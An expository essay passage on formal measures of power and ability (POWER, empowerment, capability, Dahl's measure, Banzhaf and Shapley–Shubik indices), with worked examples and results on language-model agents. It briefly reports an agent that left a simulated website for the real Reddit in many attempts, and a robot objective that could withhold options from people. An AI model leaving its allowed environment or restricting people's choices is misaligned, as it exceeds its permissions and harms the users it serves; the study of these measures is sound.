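POWER and reachability use the maximum over policies, so an agent's score depends on the best policy that exists, whether or not the agent could find it. This makes no difference at a signposted crossroads, but it matters when the right action is hard to identify.

### Locks and lotteries

A traveller's passport is in a safe with 1,000 possible combinations, and she has one try before the safe locks permanently. With the passport she can go abroad or stay at home, and without it she can only stay at home. One of her policies enters the right combination, so going abroad counts as certain under reachability. If we count the whole episode as one step and use independent uniform rewards, her POWER is 2/3 whether or not she knows the combination. Her empowerment is also 1 bit in both cases.

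We can correct this by adding her ignorance to the model. If all combinations are equally likely and her policy cannot depend on the right one, any guess gets her abroad with probability 0.001. Her POWER falls to 0.5002 and her empowerment to about 0.0005 bits. With unlimited tries, she can work through all the combinations. At a discount rate of 0.999 per try, the reachability of an open safe is then 0.63, compared with 0.999 for someone who knows the combination.

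A lottery player can't try again after choosing a losing ticket. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy chooses a winning ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the player has the power to win with high probability.

An agent can also be limited by what she can compute. Suppose the combination is the larger prime factor of a very long number printed on the door. The traveller now has all the information she needs, so the correction for ignorance no longer applies and her POWER returns to 2/3. But if she can't factor the number, she is no better off than someone who guesses.

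### What counts as being able

Philosophers have discussed similar cases when asking what "can" means. In 1976 Anthony Kenny observed that a person can pick a card that is red or black from a shuffled pack, but cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. If the order of the pack is part of the state, one action yields a red card and another a black one, so an ideal planner has complete control over the colour. Kenny's judgements fit the case where the order is hidden, in which the person is certain to pick a card that is red or black but has a 1/2 chance of each colour whatever they do.

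Ordinary speech is less consistent about luck. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) describes a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke. After the throw, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it. Schwarz argues that statements about ability have two readings, and that accidental success is enough for only one of them. POWER is closer to that reading, since it requires only that some policy would succeed.

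Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, propose an analysis that can exclude lucky guesses. On their view, someone can do a thing if there is a "practically available" action such that, if they tried it, they would do the thing. An action is usually practically available only if the person knows that it is a way to bring about the result or its opposite.

One of Mandelkern and colleagues' examples, which they credit to Timothy Williamson, is a panel of 100 buttons. One button wins a prize, and Lizzie may press only one button without knowing which one wins. She can press any of them, including the winning one, but they think it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she can win the prize. They then imagine that the buttons are in a falling plane and that one of them turns on the autopilot. If Lizzie told the crew that she could turn it on, the crew would be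 right to blame her once they learned that she didn't know which button to press.

The available actions therefore depend on the goal. Pressing button 7 is available to Lizzie if her goal is to press button 7, but not if her goal is to win the prize.

In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace object that conditional accounts of ability take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. A Markov decision process also takes this ability for granted, because it starts from a list of actions. This is less of a problem for a measure of power, which has to compare abilities without necessarily explaining what an ability is.

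### POWER for a limited planner

Turner and colleagues discuss limited agents in an appendix, using an example environment with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. From the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find both states on the left and the fifth state on the right, but it is extremely unlikely to find the third or fourth in any reasonable time.

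To measure such an agent's power, they introduce a function called pol, which takes a goal and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows for that goal. At a discount rate below 1, the definition is

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}(s) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R)}(s')\right],$$

where $V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R)}$ is the value of the policy that pol returns for the goal $R$, and $s'$ is the next state under that policy. At a rate of 1 they take the limit. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this equals ordinary POWER.

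They follow the agent through three stages of learning, assuming the rewards are independent and have the same distribution. At first it acts at random, so its power at the start is the average reward of a single state. Once it knows everything except the two rare actions, it can choose the best of three final states. When it knows the whole environment, it can choose the best of five. The table gives the agent's power at each stage, both at the start and after going left or right, for uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1.

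| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All but the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

In the second row, the left gives the agent more power than the right, but ordinary POWER, in the third row, ranks them the other way round. Empowerment does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it is 1 bit on the left and about 1.58 bits on the right at every stage.

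The agent's power at the start rises from 1/2 to 5/6 although nothing in the environment changes. Turner and colleagues accept this, and say that limited agents gain power by improving pol as well as by moving to better states. Ordinary POWER is still useful as an upper limit, since no choice of pol can exceed it. That limit may be the more important number for an AI system that might learn quickly, but it can be far too high as a measure of what someone can do today.

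In this example we could get the second row by deleting the two rare actions and calculating ordinary POWER. This works because the agent either knows an action or does not. We would need a probability to describe a darts player who hits the bullseye one time in fifty. The definition allows for this, but it gives no method for choosing pol for a real person.

### Putting human mistakes into the measure

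Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's capability using the policy the person would probably follow for a goal, which need not be the best one. In the model they suggest, the person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise favours actions that seem likely to work, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is its estimated chance of success. When the person isn't acting from habit, all actions are equally likely at $\beta = 0$, and at very high $\beta$ the person almost always chooses the action with the highest $Q$.

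Capability then treats a person's mistakes the same way as faulty equipment. Empowerment was about 0.53 bits for the lamp whose buttons each did the wrong thing one time in ten. If the buttons work but the person presses the wrong one one time in ten, empowerment stays at 1 bit. In both cases, the person's capability for each result is 0.9, and individual power with $\zeta = 1$ is about 0.85 bits.

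The difference affects what an AI system would do to increase human power. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that takes one of two orders from a person who makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability for either result is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once. If the robot first asks for confirmation, and starts again whenever the person does not confirm, capability rises to 0.964. A second request for confirmation would lower it to 0.958 because of the delay. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

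In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also model the person as cautious, assuming that the robot will do the worst thing it has not committed to avoiding. The robot can therefore increase the person's power by making commitments, for example by labelling its buttons correctly. In Lizzie's case, a reliable label would raise her capability for the prize from 1/100 to 1 if she made no mistakes. Adding the label does not change measures for ideal planners if the location of the winning button is part of the state.

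### When extra options reduce power

Measures for ideal planners satisfy weak monotonicity, but a measure that allows for mistakes can violate it. Suppose a diner wants one particular dish from a menu of $k$ dishes and $e^{\beta} = 9$. The dish she wants has a weight of 9 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so she gets it with probability $9/(8+k)$. If each dish is a possible goal, her individual power with $\zeta = 2$ is

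$$\log_2\left[k\left(\frac{9}{8+k}\right)^2\right].$$

| Dishes ($k$) | Chance of the right dish | Power, $\zeta = 1$ (bits) | Power, $\zeta = 2$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 56% | 2.17 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 32% | 2.68 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 3.00 | 0 |

With $\zeta = 2$, power is highest at eight dishes, and a diner with 64 dishes has no more power than one with a single dish. Heitzig and Potham prove that the peak is generally near $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. At $\zeta = 1$ there is no peak, because the gain in variety always outweighs the loss of reliability. This failure therefore depends on both the diner's mistakes and the preference for reliable outcomes.

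Mistakes can also make POWER fall when someone gains an option. In Sen's example, a person with twelve good options gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. If the twelve are always worth 1 and the execution is always worth 0, a person who chooses by the rule above would pick the execution by mistake with probability 1/109, so their POWER would fall from 1 to about 0.991.

Heitzig and Potham present the peak as an advantage. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, while their robot would try not to overwhelm people with choices. The result also fits the everyday observation that too many switches can make a control panel harder to use.

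But a robot with this objective would also have a reason to withhold options from people to increase their power. It would offer the fewest options to those it considered least competent. At $e^{\beta} = 3$, the best menu has only two dishes. If the robot underestimated someone, it would restrict that person's choices for no good reason. Heitzig and Potham warn that an inaccurate model of human behaviour could lead to wishful thinking.

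The size of the effect also depends on how the options are presented. Suppose the diner chooses among the 64 dishes by answering six yes-or-no questions, and answers each correctly nine times in ten. She then gets the right dish 53 per cent of the time and has about 4.2 bits of power instead of none. A robot could help her more by organising the menu this way than by removing 56 dishes from it.

Some of the violations come from the choice rule. It makes every unwanted dish equally likely to be chosen, however unpleasant, and it counts duplicates as separate options. If we add a second "on" button to the lamp, someone who wants it off has another wrong button to press. Individual power with $\zeta = 2$ then falls from 0.70 bits to 0.65, though a real person might have no trouble with the second button.

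Even if the rule is accurate, we can keep a version of weak monotonicity by applying it to what the person can actually bring about. A longer menu lowers the diner's chances of getting the old dishes, so she does not keep her old options. The same is true of Schelling's house buyer, but in the diner's case the cause is a change in her own behaviour. Individual power still rises whenever one capability rises and no other falls. The stronger claim that offering someone more can never reduce their power fails. It is reasonable for people who can easily ignore what they don't want, but we cannot assume it for everyone.

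### Estimates for language-model agents

Estimating a limited agent's power requires data on how it behaves. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a locked door blocked a simulated person's way to the goal in a small grid world. A robot first learned how the person would act for each possible goal, then learned to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

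In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure the "effective empowerment" of agents that use a language model to choose actions, such as clicking on links. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's next action and a randomly chosen later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It is calculated from the agent's own pattern of choices, whereas ordinary empowerment uses the pattern that would maximize the mutual information. Effective empowerment therefore reflects the agent's limits, but it cannot distinguish an option the agent failed to find from one it decided not to take.

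They estimate it from transcripts. A neural network learns to pick out the true later observation from among unrelated ones, first without the agent's action as input and then with it. The improvement indicates how much the action reveals about the future. In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values.

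Effective empowerment depended heavily on the agent's reasoning and memory. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving the agent a record of its last three steps raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 bits to 0.4. These changes did not alter the rules of the games, so the maximum possible empowerment from any given position stayed the same. When Song and colleagues made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum, and so did the agents' average reward.

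They also tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. On three of the four site types, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with average discounted reward. Across all 16 combinations of model and site type, the correlation was only 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of five simpler measures. A higher score did not always mean more completed tasks. On the Reddit site, GPT-4o scored 0.71 bits and completed 14 per cent of its tasks, while o3 scored 0.39 bits and completed 17 per cent. The measure agrees better with discounted reward, which was higher for GPT-4o because it needed fewer steps.

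Some high scores came from influence that served no purpose in the task, as with the board of seven useless switches. The model Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated Reddit site in about 40 per cent of its attempts, often for the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it reached raised its score without helping with its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models failed almost every task, smaller models scored higher because they made many different invalid requests and received many different error messages.

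Another of their experiments resembles the combination lock. Agents had to find a username and password on a separate page before they could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Without the memory it failed on all 20, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 even with the memory. For the agent that succeeded, entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value reflects estimation error, since true mutual information cannot be negative. POWER calculated for an ideal planner would be the same for all three agents, because some sequence of clicks and keystrokes logs in.

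## Power held and power exercised

Song and colleagues' estimates were based on what language-model agents did, so they could not distinguish an option an agent had missed from one it had declined. Researchers who study political power face the same difficulty. If a judge could impose fines but never does, records of fines will not show that power.

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss warns against the "exercise fallacy", the mistake of equating having a power with using it. The related "vehicle fallacy" equates a power with the money or weapons it rests on.

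Current philosophical accounts mostly respect the first distinction. Gilabert holds in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This definition covers power over things, oneself and other people, and includes both physical force and persuasion. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from "power-to", the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. On Bales's account, one person can have power over another without ever using it.

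### Dahl's measure

The best-known formula for power-over compares how other people behave when someone acts and when that person does not. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do so, but they would have done so anyway, so the command shows no power. A police officer who makes the traffic turn off its usual route does have power over the drivers. If $w$ is an action by one person and $x$ a response by another, the amount of power is

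$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w).$$

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1 per cent, so $M$ is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 per cent, so $M$ is 0.98. The amount of power therefore depends on the means used as well as on the two people.

$M$ can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would stay at home on Saturday morning if left alone, but who always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. $M$ is then −1. The father's empowerment is 1 bit, because his action determines what his son does, and he can keep his son at home by saying nothing. Empowerment does not measure whether an action has the intended effect or the opposite one.

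Defining power as $M$ avoids the exercise fallacy, because the professor's power over Jones is 0.98 even if the professor never makes the threat. But estimating $M$ from records requires cases with and without the action. Dahl describes a study that ranked 34 US senators by how much the Senate's chance of passing a bill varied with each senator's position. Nobody had recorded what the senators did before the votes, so the study used the votes themselves. A senator who always guessed the majority correctly and voted with it would rank at the top without having influenced anyone. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon.

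$M$ can also miss a power that someone does use. Suppose that Jones's mother would have made him read the book if the professor had not. Both probabilities are then 0.99 and $M$ is 0, although the professor's threat was enough to make Jones read it. Gilabert discusses such cases in a footnote and requires only that the outcome would not otherwise have come about in exactly the same way.

Capability has the opposite fault, because it counts results that would have happened anyway. For the person on the street corner, the goal that everyone keeps to the right has a capability of 1. If the only other goal is that everyone keeps to the left, individual power is $\log_2(1+0) = 0$ bits, which agrees with Dahl. But if the list of goals may include some that can come true together, adding "the sun rises tomorrow" raises the score to 1 bit, though the person controls neither result.

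Dahl doubted that a single scale could combine the strength of someone's power, the number of people subject to it and the range of responses it covers. He suggested that one range might be called larger than another only if it contains the other, or that one might count comparable responses. Economists later applied both approaches to opportunity sets. Culp, in notes on a partly abandoned attempt to extend Dahl's measure to several agents, also found no principled way to compare ranges across different areas of life.

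### Goals the agent would never pursue

POWER and individual power avoid the exercise fallacy because they depend on what would happen if the agent pursued each goal on a list. If someone always drinks tea, their ability to order coffee still counts towards their power.

POWER assumes the agent follows the best policy for every goal, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would ever want coffee. Capability instead uses the policy the person would probably follow, so it requires a model of how people would behave if they pursued goals they don't have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

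Anyone using such a model must choose what to change. Suppose a lifelong pacifist has never held a rifle, and we ask whether she could hit a target. If we change only her present goal, she probably misses. If we imagine that she had always wanted to shoot, she would have practised for years. Changing only her present goal is closer to what we mean by her power today, because it keeps her actual past and skills. She could still practise from now on, so her capability may be high over several years.

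If the pacifist could not bring herself to fire, we also have to decide whether changing her goal would remove her reluctance. Napel and Widgrén raised this question about phobias.

### From attainment to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities that connects what people could attain, what their behaviour reveals and what they could influence:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

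Here $G$ is the person's goal, which an observer does not know; $A$ is the person's sequence of actions; and $\xi$ is the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows. The four quantities are a floor, which is calculated from individual power; goal revelation; the influence actually generated; and empowerment.

A drinks machine can illustrate all four. It has eight buttons, for tea or coffee in a red, blue, green or white cup. It delivers nothing one time in ten, whichever button the customer presses. The customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee. She doesn't care about the cup and picks red or blue at random.

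**Goal revelation** is the mutual information between the goal and the trajectory, or how much an observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. Before the customer presses a button, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal. Seeing a cup of tea or coffee removes that uncertainty. Seeing an empty tray, which has probability 0.1, leaves it unchanged, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

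**The floor** comes from imagining an observer who always guesses that the person wanted whichever goal was attained. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. With $N$ equally likely goals, the average capability is at least $2^{I(s)}/N$, where $I(s)$ is individual power, so the observer is wrong with probability at most

$$P = 1 - \frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}.$$

Fano's inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right. It gives

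$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(P) - P\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(P)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $P$. If $P$ is higher than the error rate of random guessing, $B$ is zero. The customer has a capability of 0.9 for each drink, so with $\zeta = 1$, $P$ is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits. With $\zeta = 2$ it is only about 0.30. The floor rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when every goal is certain. The proof assumes that no trajectory attains two goals at once.

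**The influence generated** is a quantity called directed information:

$$I(A \to \xi \mid s) = \sum_t I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

At each step, directed information counts the information that the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states give. Ordinary mutual information would also count reactions. If someone puts up an umbrella whenever it rains, we can infer the weather from the umbrella, but the umbrella does not affect the weather. Revelation can't exceed directed information because the goal affects events only through the person's actions. The difference between the two measures is influence that the goal does not explain. The customer's random choice of cup adds 0.9 bits of such influence, so she generates 1.8 bits in total.

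**Empowerment** is the largest directed information that any pattern of choices could generate. The customer's own pattern is one of these, so the directed information it generates can't exceed the customer's empowerment. Using all eight buttons equally often would generate $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ bits.

Each quantity can be large while the one before it in the chain is zero. For example, the board of seven useless switches gave a person high empowerment but no revelation.

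If the customer always takes a red cup, the influence she generates falls from 1.8 bits to 0.9, the same as revelation, which is the information her trajectory gives about her goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that influence equals revelation for any deterministic pursuer, meaning someone whose goal and observations fully determine each action. They conclude that pursuing a goal and maximising directed information are opposite activities, because maximising directed information requires randomness, which a person with a goal tends to avoid.

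In the extreme case, everyone knows that a customer wants tea, and she always presses the button for tea in a red cup. Revelation and influence are then both zero. The floor does not apply, because it assumes equally likely goals. Yet she gets her tea nine times out of ten, and could get coffee just as reliably. If we measured her power by the information her behaviour generates, we would conclude that she has none, which is the exercise fallacy in mathematical form.

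### The scrambled interface

Now suppose someone swaps the machine's supplies, so that the tea buttons deliver coffee and the coffee buttons deliver tea. The customer doesn't know and keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants.

| Quantity (bits) | Working machine | Swapped machine |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power, $\zeta = 1$ | 0.53 | 0 |
| Goal revelation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Influence generated | 1.80 | 1.80 |
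| Empowerment | 2.70 | 2.70 |

An observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal just as well as before, since a cup of coffee now means that she wanted tea. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' Proposition 3 generalises this. Shuffling which goal leads to which result leaves revelation unchanged. But if pursuing one goal never attained another before the shuffle, and the shuffle moves every goal, then every capability falls to zero. Their example has the same figures as the drinks machine. Revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, but the person attains the goal 90 per cent of the time in one and never in the other. A high score on any measure that ignores which goal leads to which result therefore doesn't guarantee that people get what they want.

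The result holds only if the customer does not adapt. Once she notices the swap, she can press the other button, and her capability returns to 0.9. POWER does not change, because it assumes she already knows the best policy.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on revelation that does not require hypothetical goals. It uses the rate $p$ at which people attain the goal they are pursuing and the rate $q$ at which they would attain a randomly chosen goal on the list:

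$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; -h(p) - p\log_2 q - (1-p)\log_2(1-q).$$

We can estimate both rates from records if we know which goal each person pursued. The paper suggests using this floor to monitor how much power the users of an AI system retain. But the floor is higher for the swapped machine (0.86 bits, with $p$ = 0) than for the working machine (0.65 bits, with $p$ = 0.9 and $q$ = 0.45). So a monitor would have to check whether people succeed more often than chance, as well as how far their success rate is from chance.

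### Power that depends on other people

When we ask what would happen if someone pursued a goal, we have to assume something about how others would respond. In Tarsney's pizza example, each of the deferential friends has absolute power over the order. If three such friends are choosing one of 16 pizzas, each has 4 bits of empowerment, which makes 12 bits in total over a single pizza. These scores are consistent because we calculate each one assuming that the other two friends will give way.

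Stavrianos makes this assumption explicit in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A strategy profile specifies how each player will act for each goal they might have. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward they can get while everyone else follows the profile, averaged over that player's possible goals. Stavrianos compares teammates who do whatever a player wants, teammates who do the opposite, and teammates who pursue their own goals.

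Suppose you and a friend each name one of two pizzas, mushroom or pepperoni, and draw lots if you disagree. Your rewards for the two pizzas are independent and uniformly distributed.

| The friend names | POWER | Individual power, $\zeta = 1$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever pizza you want | 0.67 | 1 |
| Always mushroom | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Whichever pizza you don't want | 0.50 | 0 |

The rules and your own options are the same in every row, but in the last row your POWER is no higher than that of someone who has no say.

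Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in a comment that he first considered assuming that everyone else would do all they could to thwart whatever goal a player chose. He came to think this was wrong and that the other players' strategies are part of the situation, much as the current state is in a Markov decision process. Another commenter replied that we then have to find out what those strategies are, which can itself be hard.

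Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of the players' POWER is at least that total. The two are equal exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. Suppose two players each put down a coin. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, because one player is already winning and the other could win by switching to tails. The sum is 2, although there is only one point to win. If both toss their coins, neither can expect more than half a point, so the sum is 1. As players improve, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, so their total POWER tends to fall.

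In a constant-sum game where everyone plays well, one player can gain POWER only if the others lose some. This is not true of power in general. Bales argues that power-to need not come at anyone's expense, and gives the example of a researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer, which also improves other people's health.

A measure that excludes power that exists only while others defer would leave out most social power. A police officer can redirect traffic only because drivers obey, and a general depends on soldiers in the same way. Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that theories basing power on force, resources or collective acceptance all fail to identify a capacity that stays stable across social conditions.

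We could instead ask how much other people would have to change before the power disappeared. *Power and Luck* discusses Keith Dowding's proposal to vary only what others want and see whether the person still succeeds. If the friends go along with any suggestion because they are meek, each keeps control of the order even when the others would prefer something else. If they go along because they like every pizza, that control ends as soon as one of them develops a strong preference. The police officer passes this test too, since most drivers obey even when they would rather go straight on. We still should not add the friends' scores to find the group's power, because although each could determine the order alone, they could not all do so at once with different pizzas.

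The same question arises when someone's options depend on the goodwill of a more powerful agent. Bales describes AI systems that could control people against their interests but never do, and considers this a form of domination. Everyone living under such systems could still have high individual power, because the calculation holds the systems' harmless behaviour fixed. Heitzig and Potham's cautious assumption, that a robot will do the worst thing it has not committed to avoiding, would lower those scores. But if we applied it to everyone, the police officer would have almost no power over traffic, because few drivers have made a binding commitment to obey.

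## Monotonicity paradoxes of voting power indices

In a committee, we can state exactly how we assume the other members behave, because we can list every possible combination of votes. Under weighted voting, each member has a fixed number of votes, and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. Shareholders' meetings work this way, and for many years so did the European Union's Council of Ministers. One of the most widely used measures of voting power can rise for a member who gives votes away, although giving votes away should presumably not increase a member's power.

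### The formulas and the requirements

Members form a winning coalition if their votes together reach the quota. One of them is decisive if the others would fall short without that member's votes. Let $\eta_i$ be the number of winning coalitions in which member $i$ is decisive. In a committee of $n$ members, the Banzhaf measure is

$$\beta'_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

This is the probability of being decisive that came up in the dispute over preferences, when all $2^{n-1}$ combinations of the others' votes are equally likely. Dahl's formula gives the same number when we apply it to $i$'s vote and the passing of the motion. If the rewards for passing and rejecting the motion are independent and uniform, and the result is permanent, a member's POWER is $1/2 + \beta'_i/6$, so POWER ranks committee members in the same order as $\beta'_i$.

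Researchers often divide each member's score by the total:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

This normalised version is the Banzhaf index, and its values add up to 1. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) notes that it is the version usually reported.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which dates from 1954, imagines that members declare their support one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal, and the index is the probability of being that member:

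$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!},$$

where $S$ runs through the winning coalitions in which $i$ is decisive. The fraction is the share of orders in which the other members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then everyone else. Exactly one member is pivotal in each order, so these values also add up to 1.

Political scientists have proposed several requirements for such measures:

- **Local monotonicity:** a member with more votes has at least as much power as a member with fewer.
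- **Dominance:** if one member could replace another in any winning coalition without making it lose, the first has at least as much power. This extends the previous idea to committees without weighted votes.
- **Transfer, or donation:** a member who gives votes to one other member does not gain power, if nothing else changes.
- **Bloc:** a member who takes over another member's votes does not lose power. A stricter version says that the member must gain power unless the absorbed votes could never have mattered.
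- **Added blocker:** if a new member arrives with a veto but the rules otherwise stay the same, the ratio between any two existing members' power does not change.

The donation requirement is limited to a single transfer because, when several members exchange votes at once, one of them can lose votes and still gain power as a result of how the others' votes changed. In 1978 Fischer and Schotter proved that this is always possible in a large enough voting body. In their simulations it happened in up to 30 per cent of cases, whether they used the Banzhaf or the Shapley–Shubik index.

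### Giving votes away

A committee has a quota of 8, and its members have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes. The member with 5 votes gives one to the member with 3, so the votes become 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions in which the donor is decisive | 9 | 8 |
| Coalitions in which the recipient is decisive | 7 | 8 |
| Coalitions in which each small member is decisive | 1 | 0 |
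| Donor's Banzhaf measure | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| Donor's Banzhaf index | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| Donor's Shapley–Shubik index | 0.550 | 0.500 |

Before the transfer, the largest member could pass a motion either with the second largest or with all three small members. The transfer left the donor only the first route, but it also removed all the small members' influence, and the total number of decisive positions fell from 19 to 16. The donor's share of the total rose from 9/19 to 8/16.

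The bloc requirement fails in a similar way. Suppose the quota is 11 and the votes are 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The largest member takes over one of the small members and now has 7 votes. Its Banzhaf measure rises from 33/64 to 34/64, and its Shapley–Shubik index rises from about 0.524 to 0.533. But its Banzhaf index falls from 33/69 to 17/36, or from about 0.478 to 0.472, because this time the total of all members' Banzhaf measures grows, and it grows proportionately more than the largest member's own measure. Each remaining small member now needs the agreement of only three others like it, instead of four, to help the largest member pass a motion, so its chance of being decisive doubles from 1/64 to 1/32.

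These results match the general findings. Felsenthal and Machover (1995), in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, proposed the donation and bloc requirements and found that the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies both, while the Banzhaf index violates both. They concluded that these violations seriously undermine the Banzhaf index. Holler and Napel, in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, add that the absolute Banzhaf measure satisfies both requirements, as well as local monotonicity and dominance. The violations therefore come from dividing by the total, not from the formula for counting decisive votes.

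### Shares and amounts

A member's share of voting power can fall while their ability to affect the outcome rises, and the reverse can also happen. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) gives the example of three members who must all agree to pass a motion, and a fourth who has no vote. If the fourth member gains a vote and three votes are still enough, each original member's probability of being decisive rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because they no longer need the support of two particular people. Yet each original member's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Their Shapley–Shubik index also falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so the index does not measure absolute influence, even though it satisfies the donation and bloc requirements.

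Shares also hide differences between committees. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover compares two committees of seven equal members, one requiring unanimity and the other a simple majority. Both indices give every member a share of 1/7 in either committee. Under unanimity, a member is decisive only when the other six all vote yes, which has a probability of 1/64. Under simple majority, the probability of being decisive is 5/16, twenty times as high.

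Confusing the two has affected arguments about real institutions. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why four Mediterranean governments would ever vote as a bloc in the EU's Council of Ministers, since their separate Banzhaf indices added up to 0.322 and the bloc's index would be only 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the bloc would be decisive with probability 0.355, while the four governments' separate probabilities added up to 0.325. They also warned against reading much into such a sum, because it counts a vote twice when two governments are both decisive in it.

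The normalised index is still commonly used. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) uses it to measure voting power in the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors. The index is a reasonable way to assess how evenly a given rule divides influence, but it can mislead about whether a change of rule gives a particular member more influence.

Dividing any other measure of power by the total would create the same problem. If one person's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2 while their only neighbour's falls from 1 bit to 0, the first person's share rises from 75 to 100 per cent. Someone who tracked only that share would report that the first person had gained power, even though that person can do less than before.

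### A new member with a veto

The added-blocker requirement distinguishes the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik approaches even without normalising. Suppose a motion passes if Ana supports it together with Ben or Carla. Ana is decisive in three winning coalitions and Ben in one, so the ratio of their Banzhaf scores is 3. Their Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3 and 1/6, a ratio of 4. Dina then joins with a veto, so a motion now needs her support as well as Ana's and Ben's or Carla's.

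| | Banzhaf, Ana | Banzhaf, Ben | Ratio | Shapley–Shubik, Ana | Shapley–Shubik, Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Dina | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 4 |
| With Dina | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5 |

Under the Banzhaf measure, Dina agrees half the time whatever the others do, so her arrival halves everyone else's chance of being decisive and keeps the ratios between those chances the same. The Shapley–Shubik index weights coalitions by size, and Dina makes every winning coalition one member larger, which changes their relative weights. Before she joined, the coalition of all members, in which Ana is decisive but Ben is not, counted twice as much as the coalition of Ana and Ben. Now it counts three times as much as the coalition of Ana, Ben and Dina.

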